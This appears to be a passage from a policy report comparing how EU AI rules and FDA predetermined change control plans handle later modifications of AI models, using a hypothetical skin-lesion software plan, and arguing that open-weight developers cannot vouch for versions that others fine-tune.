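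Providers can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply. For models with systemic risk, the code calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust to attacks such as fine-tuning and that take into account how the developer releases the model. This comes close to calling for tamper resistance, but the code sets no modification budget, so a developer can't tell whether to test 50 fine-tuning steps or 50,000. The code also calls on providers to protect model weights from theft until they publish them.

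Providers that do not follow the code must show compliance another way and may face more questions about later modifications. The 2025 guidelines mention that the Commission could make a code generally valid throughout the EU, but the Omnibus has since removed that power.

Under the EU AI Act, developers who publish a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. They do not have to keep a technical record of training, testing and evaluation results for the authorities, but they still have to publish a summary of the training data. The Act's rationale is that publishing the weights and information about the model provides transparency. However, the missing record could help an outsider judge whether a developer removed hazardous knowledge from the model or never trained the model on it.

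One new EU rule does take modification into account. Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems that lack reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification." This phrase in effect sets a qualitative modification budget. The regulation does not define "significant," so it is unclear whether a cheap fine-tuning run qualifies, which will matter a great deal for open-weight image generators.

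### Change plans for medical devices

In the US, a change to a medical device can require the manufacturer to apply to the FDA again. For AI software that improves through retraining, this could mean repeated applications for similar updates. The FDA therefore accepts a *predetermined change control plan*, which it reviews together with the application for the device. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

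A predetermined change control plan has three parts, which are also in the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the software, evaluate performance and introduce updates. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The manufacturer should also show which parts of the protocol apply to each modification.

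Skin-lesion software is one of the FDA's example scenarios. The following plan for such software is hypothetical, and the figures are invented.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain up to four times a year on new images. Add phone cameras that meet a stated resolution. |
| Data management | Images from at least five clinics, with biopsy results. No patient appears in both the training and test data. |
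| Retraining | Same network design and a fixed rule for when to stop |
| Performance evaluation | At least 368 of 400 melanomas detected (92%), with separate results for each skin tone and camera |
| Update procedures | Notice to clinics and a way to return to the previous version |
| Impact assessment | New cameras may distort colors, so each one needs its own test. |

If a retrained version detects only 350 melanomas, the company keeps the old version. The plan does not include offering the software to patients at home, so the company could not make that change under it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains which changes still require a new application.

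The protocol has to limit how many versions the company may test before it must stop and find out what is wrong. A version that really detects 90% of melanomas would still pass this test about one time in ten. If the company trained eight such versions and tested each on 400 new cases, the chance that at least one passed would be more than half.

### What an open-weight developer cannot promise

Like the EU exception for changes settled in advance, the FDA's plans cover only changes that the company has described beforehand. In the US, the FDA reviews the description. In the EU, it becomes part of the conformity assessment, which the provider carries out itself for uses such as hiring. The EU threshold for general-purpose models doesn't involve describing changes in advance.

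| | EU high-risk systems | EU general-purpose models | US device plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a change brings new duties | It is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | It takes more than a third of the original training compute | It is outside the plan and significant enough to need a new application |
| Who answers for the changed version | The provider, or a customer who substantially modifies the system | The modifier if above the threshold; below it, there is no new provider | The manufacturer |
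| Status in December 2026 | Main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Available to manufacturers |

An FDA plan works because the manufacturer chooses the changes, tests each new version and can withhold one that fails. The FDA doesn't need to know the worst model that someone could make from the weights, because it approves only the versions the manufacturer will release. In the notation used earlier, the plan does not limit R(θ, B). It also deals mainly with errors in a device that everyone wants to work, whereas a safeguard on an open-weight model has to withstand people who try to defeat it.

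The developer of an open-weight model could write a similar plan for its own updates, but not for other people's versions, which it can't test or withdraw. To qualify for the EU's open-source exemptions, the developer has to let anyone modify the model freely, although the license may include reasonable safety restrictions on use.

The code of practice also depends on an organization that can assign responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it. Nobody has these roles for the thousands of modified models on a hosting site.

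An open-weight model can still be part of a product with an approved change plan. A medical device manufacturer could download one and describe to the FDA how it will fine-tune and test its copy. The approval would cover the versions in the manufacturer's device, but not copies that a hospital or anyone else downloads and changes.
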